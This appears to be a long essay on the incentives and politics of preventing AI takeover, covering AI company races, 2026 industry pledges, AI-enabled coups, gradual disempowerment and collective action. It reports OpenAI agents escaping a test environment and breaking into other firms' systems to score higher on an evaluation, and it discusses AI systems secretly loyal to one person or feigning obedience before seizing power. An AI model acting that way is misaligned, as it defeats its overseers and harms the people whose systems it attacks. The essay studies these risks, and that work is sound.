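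Courts therefore cannot give companies a full incentive to be careful about the largest disasters. Amodei argues that AI companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but that liability alone cannot ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

A cap on financial losses helps explain why a founder would be careless about disasters he expects to survive, but not why he would gamble with his own life. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Damage on that scale would ruin most companies without necessarily killing their owners.

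A founder may take a mortal risk because he is too optimistic to see it as one. Suppose five founders all use the 19.4% threshold, and put the risk of launching today at 5%, 15%, 30%, 45% and 60%. If they acted on their average estimate of 31%, they would wait almost five years. But any of them can launch alone, and by their own estimates the two most optimistic should do so at once. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It gets worse as more companies become able to launch, because the lowest of twenty estimates is usually lower than the lowest of five. People who think the technology is too dangerous to build are also unlikely to found a company that builds it.

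Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices could make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. But VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. This apparent difference in confidence fits the idea that more optimistic people end up making the decisions, although executives may also know things that their staff do not.

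### What the companies did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems to score higher on an evaluation. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

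Axios reported that the signers blamed "intense competitive pressure" for companies' inability to slow down alone. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, also appealed to self-preservation: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." These employees have more to lose from a slowdown than almost anyone, since their pay and often their shares depend on their companies' success. Many of them signed anyway, which is some evidence that fear of a disaster can outweigh a financial stake, though signing requires little sacrifice and commits nobody to a date.

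Amodei's September essay went further and called for slower progress now. He proposed that

- independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's;
- companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development;
- democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed the essay within an hour, Altman endorsed it an hour and a half later, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called its direction correct that evening. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

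The race model can explain both the companies' haste and this sudden agreement. Each company cuts precautions because it expects its rivals to, and each would gain from a rule that bound them all. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If the danger is large, a delay of that length should be acceptable to most of the groups above, including the grandmother.

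But the companies also had a simpler motive. Members of Congress were demanding action less than two months before an election, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that a public commitment to safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Endorsing an essay is also much easier than slowing down. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

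On 30 November Amodei announced a larger sacrifice. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security, as Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) relayed. If safety improves by 10% a year, six weeks would lower a 50% risk by only about 0.6 percentage points. The delay may matter more as a signal, since Anthropic gave up part of its lead before any law required its rivals to do the same. It was still far shorter than the year or two that Amodei had said would make a large difference, and he continued to reject a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

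Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman responded to the same pressures differently. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the day of Amodei's announcement, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also defended competition between companies, because it gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Competition does have that benefit, but in the race model a close rival also makes the leader cut precautions.

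### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, thinks the companies want regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect them from competitors. In September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said a refusal would expose their real motive. In November he objected that Amodei's proposals would impose fixed costs that only large companies can absorb.

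Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was suspicious for a different reason. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf wants regulation but does not want Amodei to design it.

Sacks's dare is a poor test of sincerity. In the worked example, a leader that raises its precautions from 0.4 to 0.5 on its own loses the race to a less careful team. A founder who sincerely feared disaster could therefore refuse to slow down alone and still want a law that slowed everyone. A purely selfish leader would also want that law, since it would let him keep his lead and survive to benefit from it. His support for the law is therefore weak evidence of his motives. Even if we knew them, we would learn little about whether the law would be good for the nurse in Ohio.

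Different rules would burden different companies. Amodei's November proposals include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to help develop the next one. A small firm that adapts existing models for hospitals or warehouses would lose almost nothing from this wait, but Anthropic would lose a lot. Mandatory risk assessments and outside audits could burden the small firm far more, unless the law exempted it. Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against the audits than against the wait. VandeHei and Allen add that small models also pose risks, particularly if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

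Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry so that others will copy its safety practices also makes rivals race harder. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but thinks his company's record justifies the strategy. Rivals probably do both. If they copy Anthropic's speed more readily than its precautions, the strategy could make everyone less safe despite Anthropic's sincerity.

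### A race between countries

An American law could require every American company to take the same precautions, but it would not bind Chinese companies. In September Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because otherwise projects in those countries would pull ahead.

Here ordinary people may side with the builders. The nurse in Ohio does not care which American company wins, but she may care a great deal whether the United States or China does, especially if she thinks the winner could dominate the loser. Her *e* is then well above zero, as is the *e* of a nurse in Wuhan who fears American domination. Each might accept a greater risk of AI takeover to prevent the other country's rulers from taking over.

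In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race would be a bad bet even for someone with those fears. At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. The race could also start a war, for example if a country feared it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent. And either side might lose control of its AI before using it against the other.

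They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, Americans who accept more risk to stay ahead may provoke the race they fear losing. They would do better to offer China mutual limits while China would still give up little by accepting them.

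## When a few people control AI

The nurses in Ohio and Wuhan each fear the other country's rulers, but they may have as much reason to fear their own. Stopping AI systems from seizing power does not determine which people will hold it. If the likely alternative to an AI takeover is rule by a handful of people who control AI, an ordinary person may gain much less from preventing the takeover than premise 1 suggests.

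### Three outcomes instead of two

Suppose the nurse in Ohio scores each outcome on a scale where her own death is 0 and life under widely shared control of AI is 1. A human takeover is worth *a* to her, and an AI takeover is worth *b*. A measure that moves probability *p* from AI takeover to shared control gains her

*p*(1 − *b*),

but a measure that moves the same probability to human takeover gains her only

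*p*(*a* − *b*),

which is negative if she would fare worse under the human ruler.

Redwood Research guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people. If a survivor's life would be worth 0.6 to the nurse, *b* is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. If inspectors find and fix a dangerous flaw in a new system, and this lowers the chance of AI takeover by two percentage points and leaves control shared, she gains 0.02 × (1 − 0.3), or 0.014. That is as good for her as cutting her own risk of death by 1.4 percentage points.

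Suppose instead that engineers remove the same two percentage points of risk by making the system perfectly obedient to one man, who uses it to seize power. If he leaves her fairly free and comfortable, *a* might be 0.7, and she gains 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.008. If he is a tyrant and *a* is 0.1, she loses 0.004, so she is worse off even though the risk of an AI takeover has fallen.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats this as a dilemma for AI alignment in general. An AI that shares its controllers' goals has no reason to overthrow them, but it may give them more power than any human can be trusted with. The dilemma is less severe if developers can make an AI put the law above its owner's orders, because successful alignment would then make shared control more likely.

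People will also disagree about *a* far more than about *b*. A misaligned AI would have little reason to prefer one party or religion to another, so an AI takeover threatens almost everyone alike. But a human ruler has supporters and enemies. A supporter might put *a* at 0.8, while a journalist who had exposed the ruler's crimes might put it close to zero. The supporter would welcome both the inspectors and the obedient system, while the journalist would welcome only the inspectors.

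### How a small group could seize power

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Between 1950 and 2010 there were more than 200 successful coups, but mature democracies rarely saw so much as an attempt, because their soldiers stayed loyal to democratic institutions and expected other soldiers to do the same. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection, since a leader with enough capable machines would not have to persuade anyone. They describe three risk factors:

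- AI systems that replace soldiers and officials might openly obey one leader.
- Systems that appear to serve an institution might be secretly loyal to someone else.
- A few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

The people best placed to exploit these are the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and senior military officers. A head of state can openly demand obedience as commander-in-chief. The head of an AI company has more opportunity to create secret loyalties, especially once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors and few employees are left to notice. This would require AI well beyond what existed when Forethought published the analysis, but not a fully automated army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

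A human takeover could also turn into an AI takeover. The leader of a coup would have to rely on AI systems, but letting other people check them would be especially risky during the coup because most people would oppose him. If the systems were only pretending to be loyal, they could let him win and then remove him. A misaligned AI might even look for someone planning a coup and offer to help, much as the conquistadors gained power by siding with some local rulers against others.

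Because the two dangers overlap, many precautions work against both:

| Measure | Effect on human takeover | Effect on AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits for hidden goals | Lowers the risk by exposing secret loyalties | Lowers the risk by exposing misaligned goals |
| Security that stops even senior insiders from altering a model | Lowers the risk | Lowers the risk, because a misaligned AI would find it harder to pass its goals to its successors |
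| Training AI to refuse illegal orders | Lowers the risk | Probably lowers the risk |
| Buying military AI from several independent suppliers | Lowers the risk | Probably lowers the risk, unless the systems share a flaw |
| Merging all leading AI work into one national project | Raises the risk | May lower the risk by ending the race at home and improving security |

The nurse has reason to support the first four measures whichever takeover she fears more, but for the last she has to decide which one that is. Forethought advises against a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

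### Whether a human ruler would be worse

Davidson has argued that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, and he leans towards that view. Developers reward AI systems for being honest, patient and helpful, and can watch them more closely than anyone watches a growing child. Evolution, by contrast, often favoured people who were selfish when they could get away with it. Davidson therefore expects a typical AI to live up to human moral standards better than a typical person does.

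But typical AIs and typical people do not take over the world. If an AI did, its training must have failed, and Davidson accepts that its values would probably be worse than average. He thinks the failure would mostly show that the AI had not learned to defer to people, and would be weaker evidence about whether it was kind. A person who took over the world would probably be unusually vain and ruthless. Such a person might also want revenge or enjoy cruelty, traits that developers have no reason to train into an AI.

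Critics replied that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human takeover to kill everyone, because many unintended AI goals would leave no room for living people. Hardly any competent human wants humanity to die out. Once people have food and shelter, most of what they want involves other people, even if only to dominate them. Critics also doubted that the good behavior of current chatbots will last, because developers increasingly train AI on long tasks with automatic scoring, which rewards completing the task. Davidson had raised this problem himself.

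One participant answered that every conqueror so far has needed other people. Hitler murdered millions but protected his inner circle, which he needed to stay in power. A ruler with AI companions funnier and more devoted than any human might not bother to keep eight billion people alive.

Much of this debate concerns how well each ruler would use the resources of other stars, which hardly matters to the nurse. She cares mainly about how likely each ruler is to kill her. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a human ruler would kill her, and otherwise she would have a life worth 0.7. Then *a* is 0.56, well above the 0.3 she expects from an AI takeover.

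The risk of cruelty could make a human takeover worse for someone than an AI takeover. If she sees a 5% chance that the ruler would torment her for life, scores that at −10, and expects a life worth 0.7 otherwise, then *a*, the expected value of her life under him, falls to 0.165. Most people have little reason to think a dictator would single them out, so a human takeover is probably the smaller danger to them. Someone who belongs to a group the dictator hates could reasonably prefer an AI takeover.

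### A disaster that almost nobody wants

Forethought expects that a coup by a small group would appal almost everyone, including most of the people who could prevent one. It also argues that even powerful leaders should want strong safeguards if they choose the rules behind a veil of ignorance, before they know who will be able to break them.

As a rough calculation, suppose 100 powerful people each have a 1% chance of becoming dictator, and the losers can expect a life a tenth as good as ordinary life under shared control. Each of them should prefer a firm ban on coups unless being dictator is more than 90 times as good as that ordinary life. But if one of them later sees that he has a 60% chance of success, he should prefer a coup as long as being dictator is more than 1.6 times as good. The same selfish person could support the ban today and break it in five years, so the safeguards have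 to be in place before anyone has a clear lead.

An outcome that everyone dislikes may still happen. In one online discussion, a participant suggested that a successful AI-enabled coup would be partly reassuring, because AI systems that could have kept power for themselves but handed it to the coup's leader would apparently be aligned. Another participant thought stronger evidence pointed the other way, because such a coup could happen in the United States only if the world had failed to stop something almost nobody wanted, even though workable precautions were available. Those precautions include audits and good security, which also protect against misaligned AI, so a world that had neglected them would probably be in danger from AI as well.

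The second participant's reasoning is a problem for MacAskill, who expects people to prevent an AI takeover largely because they so strongly want to avoid one. The reasoning does not show that a coup is likely, but a coup would be good evidence that an interest nearly everyone shares can fail to protect people even when protection is available.

The same discussion raised the possibility that a human takeover could save people from an AI takeover by ending the race to build more powerful systems. If a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, the argument goes, people should welcome it whenever the chance of an AI takeover is above 10%. The nurse should prefer the dictator only if that chance is above 43%, because with *a* at 0.7 and *b* at 0.3, she loses 0.3 under a human takeover and 0.7 under an AI takeover, compared with shared control.

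Even this overstates the case for the dictator. His coup succeeds only if his AI obeys him, and if AI is that obedient, an AI takeover was probably unlikely anyway. His rule would mostly replace shared human control, and it would save few people from misaligned AI.

### Losing influence without a coup

A small elite could also end up in control without plotting to. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine start from the claim that governments and companies look after people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. A government pays for schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. If AI did nearly all the work, that money would come from AI companies instead. Parents might still want a human teacher for their children, but the government would have no financial reason to pay one.

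Drago and Laine compare such a government with a rentier state, which gets its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. Rentier states often suffer from a resource curse, in which the rulers grow rich while most people stay poor. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because an oil state still needs people to pump the oil and guard the palace, and its oil will eventually run out.

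Their own examples show that the curse is not automatic. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been ruled by its own autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), which uses the same analogy to argue for a tax on AI, is therefore wrong to say that most Omanis live in abject poverty. Its advice to pass the tax while governments still need their citizens is more persuasive.

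Drago and Laine, drawing on the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, argue that rulers in countries like Oman built welfare states because they feared revolt. If they are right, resource income lets a ruler neglect his people but does not make him do so, and fear of revolt can give him a reason to look after them even when he doesn't need their taxes. This explanation makes AI look more dangerous, because a government with constant surveillance and armed drones would have much less to fear from a crowd.

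It is also hard to tell how much of the harm comes from the resource itself. A reply defending the series *The Intelligence Curse* quoted the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who wrote that economies and institutions shape each other. That is plausible, but it means that bad government may have come first in some countries. Economists also dispute a separate version of the curse, in which oil and gas production crowds out manufacturing. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse?*, finds no support for it in Norway, Chile, Australia or the United States.

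### Norway and the pensioners

Norway is the most encouraging counterexample. It put its oil money into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and it remains one of the world's healthiest democracies. Drago and Laine warn that few countries can copy it, because Norway had honest officials, working courts and decades of stable democracy before it found oil. They cite research suggesting that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but that those that were already strong democracies did not.

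Drago and Laine are too pessimistic about the prospects of many of the people who will live through the arrival of advanced AI. The United States and most of Europe built their democracies before any windfall from AI, as Norway did before its windfall from oil. They may be less well run than Norway, but they resemble it more than they resemble Equatorial Guinea.

Norway's voters have kept control of oil wealth they did little to earn, but the state has always needed them. They staffed the ministries and the army, and they could have shut down the oil platforms by going on strike. So we can't infer from Norway whether voters would keep control if the state could run without them.

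Pensioners are a closer test, since they have mostly stopped working and would struggle to revolt. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay on AI and political power, proposes that a group has power if it can coordinate and can either fight or withhold vital work. The essay describes retired baby boomers as the most powerful group in every Western country, even though pensioners should be powerless by that rule. It suggests they have this power because the people with the jobs and the guns do not want chaos.

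Pensioners' votes matter because younger people count them and enforce the result. Office workers are in a similar position. Services make up about 80% of the French economy, but lorry drivers and dockers can still paralyse the country, and the essay suggests that everyone else's political influence partly depends on them. It acknowledges that this is hard to test, because democracies could look perfectly healthy until the last vital worker was replaced.

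Once machines did the vital work and strikes had lost their force, ordinary people's influence would depend on whether those machines respected elections. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a political remedy because it expects people to keep the power to vote and regulate AI. That would be right if automated police and soldiers obeyed the law even when a president who had lost an election ordered them to break it. Precautions against coups would therefore also protect people from the intelligence curse, because they would give votes some force.

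### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from governments to the economy and culture. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to function. AI could weaken both kinds of influence without any AI system trying to seize power.

Wages make up about 60% of American GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so most production serves people who earned their money by working. If AI did the work, that money would by default no longer go to workers, and companies that kept humans in charge of decisions would lose business to faster rivals. In culture, a belief that ruined the people who held it used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it however much damage it did. In government, officials and soldiers can use their judgement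 or refuse an order, and a state that replaced them with AI would lose that check.

Kulveit and colleagues give an example of how these can fail to correct one another. A government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it, which makes them more vulnerable to a bad government.

How much an ordinary person loses depends on prices as well as income. If the economy grows a hundredfold while people's share of it falls to 5%, they have five times as much money as before. But if AI companies' demand for land and energy has made both ten times as expensive, people can afford only half as much of either, though films and medical advice may be nearly free. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle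 to meet basic needs.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson objects that the process would not disempower everyone. Unless AI systems own property, the profits go to the humans who own the companies. If AIs earn wages, competition between copies might push their wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax anything left over. The few dozen people who run the leading countries and companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control. Davidson guesses that a future in which all humans lose power even though AI is technically aligned is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

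David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, replied with a historical example in an interview with Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that England's aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see industry growing around them, yet they lost their dominant position and other people ended up with most of the new wealth.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment*, used the same aristocrats to argue that a group's decline need not be a bad thing. Their history partly supports him, since English nobles lost power slowly and many kept their houses. But Russian nobles lost their houses within a few years of 1917, and some were killed. A group that has lost power can still live well, but only as long as the people in power choose to leave it alone.

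Davidson's criticism is a good one, but it should not reassure the nurse. He accepts that most people might lose their influence while a small number of owners and officials kept theirs. She is not one of those few, so it matters little to her whether they eventually lose control too, unless the AI systems that replaced them would treat her worse. More comfortingly, he points out that a gradual process leaves time to respond, which a coup does not. But governments have had decades of warning about climate change and have done less than their own scientists advise.

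### How generous an elite would need to be

Carvalho (2025) suggests in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that rule by an AI oligarchy may not be much better than an AI catastrophe. He explores a worst case in which the rich no longer need workers, soldiers or customers. They then have no reason to pay for public education or a basic income, and might eventually see no reason for most people to exist.

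For an outcome that bad, the elite would have to be extraordinarily stingy as well as selfish. Giving eight billion people $20,000 each per year would cost $160 trillion annually, more than the world now produces. In an economy a thousand times larger, it would cost a little over 0.1% of output. Rich countries gave about 0.3% of their national income in foreign aid in 2024, much of it to people whose work and votes they did not need.

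Several of the largest donors have since cut their aid, and the people who depended on it had no vote on the cuts. The early years would also be harder, because an elite would have to give up far more than 0.1% before the economy had grown. So I think a comfortable life under an oligarchy is quite likely if growth is fast, but it isn't assured. That is still a better prospect than life under a misaligned AI, which might not care about people at all.

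### What distrust of elites does to support for safety

A voter who distrusts the people building AI has an extra reason to support some measures against AI takeover, such as letting outsiders inspect AI models and preventing companies' chief executives from altering them in secret. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that anyone who values liberty should be among the strongest advocates of technical work on AI safety, because a disaster would give governments an excuse to take control of the technology.

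This complicates MacAskill's hope that warning shots will bring out people's latent desire to prevent AI takeover. A frightening accident might well do so, but frightened voters might accept a single national project with emergency powers. That would reduce the risk of AI takeover while increasing the risk that a few people control AI.

Distrust weakens support most for measures that concentrate control. Suppose a national project would shift five percentage points of probability from AI takeover to shared control. With *b* at 0.3, that is worth 0.035 to the nurse. But the project would also shift some probability from shared control to human takeover. If *a* is 0.7, she should support it unless it raises the chance of a human takeover by more than about 12 points. If she expects a tyrant and puts *a* at 0.1, the limit is about 4 points. She could therefore disagree with a more trusting neighbour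 about the project even if they agreed on every fact about AI.

Drago and Laine also object to a pause, which they think would require a dramatic concentration of power. They quote PauseAI, a campaign group that wants an international body to control the training of large models, as conceding that "centralization of AI might make takeover risks worse". But a body that can only forbid dangerous AI is much less threatening than a project that builds and commands it, because inspectors with no superintelligent AI cannot replace the army with machines that obey them. The danger would return if the governments enforcing the ban exempted their own military laboratories, so a distrustful voter should care more about the exemptions than about the length of the pause.

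If a national project went ahead anyway, Forethought would want legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee it, and would let several organisations sell access to its systems. The president's supporters may see no need for these limits while he is in office. But the project could outlast his presidency, and they might give *a* a much lower value under his successor.

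## Why a shared interest may not lead to action

An independent inspectorate for AI companies would leave nearly everyone better off, if the first four premises hold for it. Premise 5 adds that people see this and can act on it. They may not, because even when a measure's total benefits clearly outweigh its drawbacks, each person who works for it can give up more than they personally gain.

### Leaving the work to others

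In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that rational, selfish members of a large group will not voluntarily work for their common goal, even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. Olson thought they would work for it only if someone forced them or rewarded each of them separately for helping. He was arguing against the common belief that people who share an interest will organise to pursue it.

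People who share an interest in preventing AI takeover may still not act on it, because a lower risk protects everyone, including those who did nothing to reduce it. Suppose $10 billion of safety research, or about $30 from each American, would cut everyone's risk of death by a hundredth of a percentage point. At $10 million per statistical life, that reduction is worth $1,000 to each person, so each would gain $970 if they all paid. But one person's $30 buys that person only about three ten-thousandths of a cent's worth of safety, and someone who keeps the $30 still gets the protection that other people's donations pay for. If everyone is selfish, they all keep their money, and the research isn't funded unless the government collects the $30 as a tax.

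Small groups are more likely than large ones to act on a shared interest, because one member may gain enough to pay for the whole effort alone, and members can easily see who isn't contributing. In many of the trade associations Olson discusses, a few firms bore nearly half the cost.

The AI industry fits this pattern. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists the main donors to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that wants a single federal law to override state AI laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. For these donors, unlike the nurse, such spending can be a good investment. If a strict law would cost a donor $1 billion, giving $25 million is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of that law by more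 than 2.5 percentage points.

In a footnote, Olson allows an exception for members of a utopian movement, who may expect a benefit so vast, perhaps infinite, that even a minuscule increase in its probability justifies their effort. The exception would apply to the nurse if she put an infinite value on her own survival, and she would then send the $30 and everything else she owns. But people accept a small risk of death to drive to the cinema, so they don't value survival infinitely. At $10 million per life, the nurse's stake in preventing a takeover is large but finite, and almost none of it depends on her own donation.

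### Why voters may not find out

The same reasoning applies to learning about the danger. In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, Downs (1957) compared what a voter gains from political information with the effort of getting it. Studying the candidates benefits her only if her vote decides the election, because otherwise the same candidate wins whatever she does. In a passage from his book of the same year, reproduced by the blog Cafe Hayek (2017), Downs wrote that her vote is "lost in a sea of other votes". She therefore does best to stay uninformed, which is now called rational ignorance.

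Two Senate candidates might both promise "safe AI", even though one would let federal inspectors stop the release of a dangerous model and the other would ask companies to publish a report. A voter might need ten hours of reading to find this difference and judge whether it matters. Her vote is very unlikely to decide the election, so she would benefit more from spending those hours choosing a car, since she will get the one she chooses. The second candidate can therefore win worried voters with the slogan alone.

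A bigger danger does little, if anything, to strengthen the argument from self-interest. Downs held that his conclusion is true "no matter how tremendous a loss" the voter would suffer if the wrong party won, since the chance of casting the deciding vote is so small. He also thought that voters' ignorance gives extra influence to anyone who can pay to inform them selectively. For example, an AI company can afford to tell millions of people about AI's role in cancer research and leave out the risks.

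Ignorant voters can still choose well as a group if their mistakes are independent. For example, if 10,000 people each have a 51% chance of picking the better candidate, the majority picks correctly about 98% of the time. But mistakes about AI are unlikely to be independent, because voters watch the same advertisements and many may assume that a polite chatbot is safe.

People also learn some things without trying. Downs describes "free" information that reaches people through friends, colleagues and the radio, whether or not they want to vote well. The nurse can learn more about AI from an accident that leads the news for a week than from all the reading she would ever choose to do. Advocates of AI safety who count on accidents to warn the public are in effect relying on this kind of information.

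### What one vote is worth

Take a policy that would cut everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $10,000 to one American. Suppose an election will settle whether it passes. With a one in ten million chance of deciding it, the nurse's vote is worth only a tenth of a cent to her, but far more if she also cares about other people:

| Whose safety she counts | Value of her vote |
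|---|---|
| Her own | 0.1 cents |
| Her own and that of 20 relatives and friends, all equally | 2 cents |
| Her own, and that of 340 million Americans at 1% of the weight | $3,400 |
| Everyone's equally | $340,000 |

So even extended self-interest gives her no reason to spend an hour voting, but a slight concern for strangers does. If she values the hour at $20, she should vote as long as she cares about a stranger at least 1/17,000 as much as she cares about herself.

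Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan made this argument in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007). In a larger electorate each vote is less likely to decide the result, but the result affects more people. These effects roughly cancel for someone with a little concern for others, so the value of voting to them stays about the same as the country grows, while its value to a purely selfish person shrinks towards zero. They add that turnout partly corrects itself, because each vote is more likely to decide the result when fewer people vote.

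The $3,400 estimate is generous. In a safe state, the nurse's chance of deciding a presidential election might be one in a billion. If victory for the better candidate also made the policy only ten percentage points more likely to pass, the value of her vote would fall to $3.40. Few people apply a 1% weight consistently. Someone who did would give a dollar to any charity that could use it to do strangers more than $100 worth of good. But in a close race the conclusion holds even at weights much smaller than 1%, and the selfish return isn't worth an hour on any plausible figures.

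Nearly everyone may have a selfish interest in a policy that prevents AI takeover and still need some concern for others, or a sense of duty, before they act on it. This counts against the idea that self-interest will lead people to prevent takeover without any appeal to morality.

Self-interest can still determine how the nurse votes, because once she is in the booth, for whatever reason, choosing the candidate who would make her safer takes no extra effort. Her selfish fears could therefore have a lot of influence on her vote and almost none on whether she donates, marches or reads a bill.

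### Using a technology one fears

More than a billion people use AI, including many who say they fear where it is heading. Their use of it does not necessarily mean that they are not afraid.

Suppose the nurse uses a chatbot to write up her notes, and it saves her three hours a week. If all one billion users gave AI up, the companies would lose so much income that progress might slow and the risk of a takeover might fall. Suppose this would lower her own risk of death by half a percentage point, which is worth $50,000 to her. Her own abstention would contribute a billionth of that benefit, or five thousandths of a cent, and she would lose 150 hours a year. She might also fall behind colleagues who kept using the chatbot, and this disadvantage could grow as AI spreads.

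The nurse's subscription shows only that she values three hours a week more than the effect of her own abstention, which is practically zero. She would make the same choice whether she thought a takeover harmless or catastrophic. Economists often infer what people want from what they buy, and this works well for most goods; if she buys tea instead of coffee, she probably prefers tea. But a vote on a rule that bound everyone would be a better test of her fear of a takeover than her subscription is. Similarly, a fisherman may vote for a quota to save the cod and still catch all he can until it takes effect.

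Someone who enjoys using a chatbot to write her notes but wants no AI more powerful than today's is not necessarily inconsistent, even if her own choice to use it matters. The chatbot probably can't seize power, and a law against superintelligence could still allow it.

Widespread use of AI makes preventing a takeover harder in the long run. It pays for the next generation of models, and people who have built their working lives around AI will lose more from any law that restricts it. Gradual disempowerment could advance through millions of choices to use AI, each sensible for the person who makes it.

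### What can bring people to act

Politicians solve part of the problem because they want votes. In an afterword added in 1971, Olson accepted that a politician may propose laws in the interest of a group with no lobby, such as consumers or farm labourers, to win their support. The group's members then only have to vote, and he thought this takes so little effort that many people don't take the effort into account. He quoted Samuel Johnson, who believed that the English of his day would vote twenty to one to restore their exiled royal family but would not give twenty shillings to bring it about.

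Campaigners against AI takeover may have the support of a public like Johnson's. In March 2026 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for the Stop the AI Race march. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, in a city with a long tradition of protest. Turnout should be small when people can get the benefit without marching, so it is weak evidence of how many of those who stayed at home agreed.

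Organisations can also give people a reason to join besides the shared interest. The American Farm Bureau grew out of local associations whose members got priority for advice from government farming experts. Its membership fell from 466,000 in 1921 to 163,000 in 1933, even though its lobbying had become more useful to farmers. Olson attributes the fall to a new limit on how much help the experts could give only to members. Farmers seem to have joined for the advice, with the lobbying as a by-product.

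A nurses' union could work against AI takeover in the same way. Nurses join for better pay and legal protection, and the union could spend a little of their dues on lobbying for AI inspections, even though none of them would pay for that lobbying separately. But its members' most pressing worries about AI are staffing levels and surveillance at work, and a sensible union will spend the money on those first.

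Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, nevertheless wants to build the movement from such worries. He told Transformer that the people AI has already hurt will fight hardest, as Olson's theory would predict, since they have the most at stake individually. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that such a coalition would drop preventing extinction from its demands. He argues that data-centre moratoriums can rally a crowd but are not necessarily good policy. Both could be right, because a coalition needs members with immediate grievances, and those members will reasonably want their own grievances dealt with first. The most useful demands for preventing a takeover are therefore those that also address these grievances, such as making companies liable for what their systems do.

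John Sherman, who runs a group that warns the public about extinction, said the task is "persuading people that they can make a difference". Given the arithmetic, that message can't be true for a purely selfish person, only for someone who counts the difference they make to other people.

### After the July break-in

MacAskill's answer to these obstacles is that warning shots could rouse people, "unlocking enormous societal attention", as he wrote in Forethought's newsletter. The second half of 2026 is a first test of whether they do.

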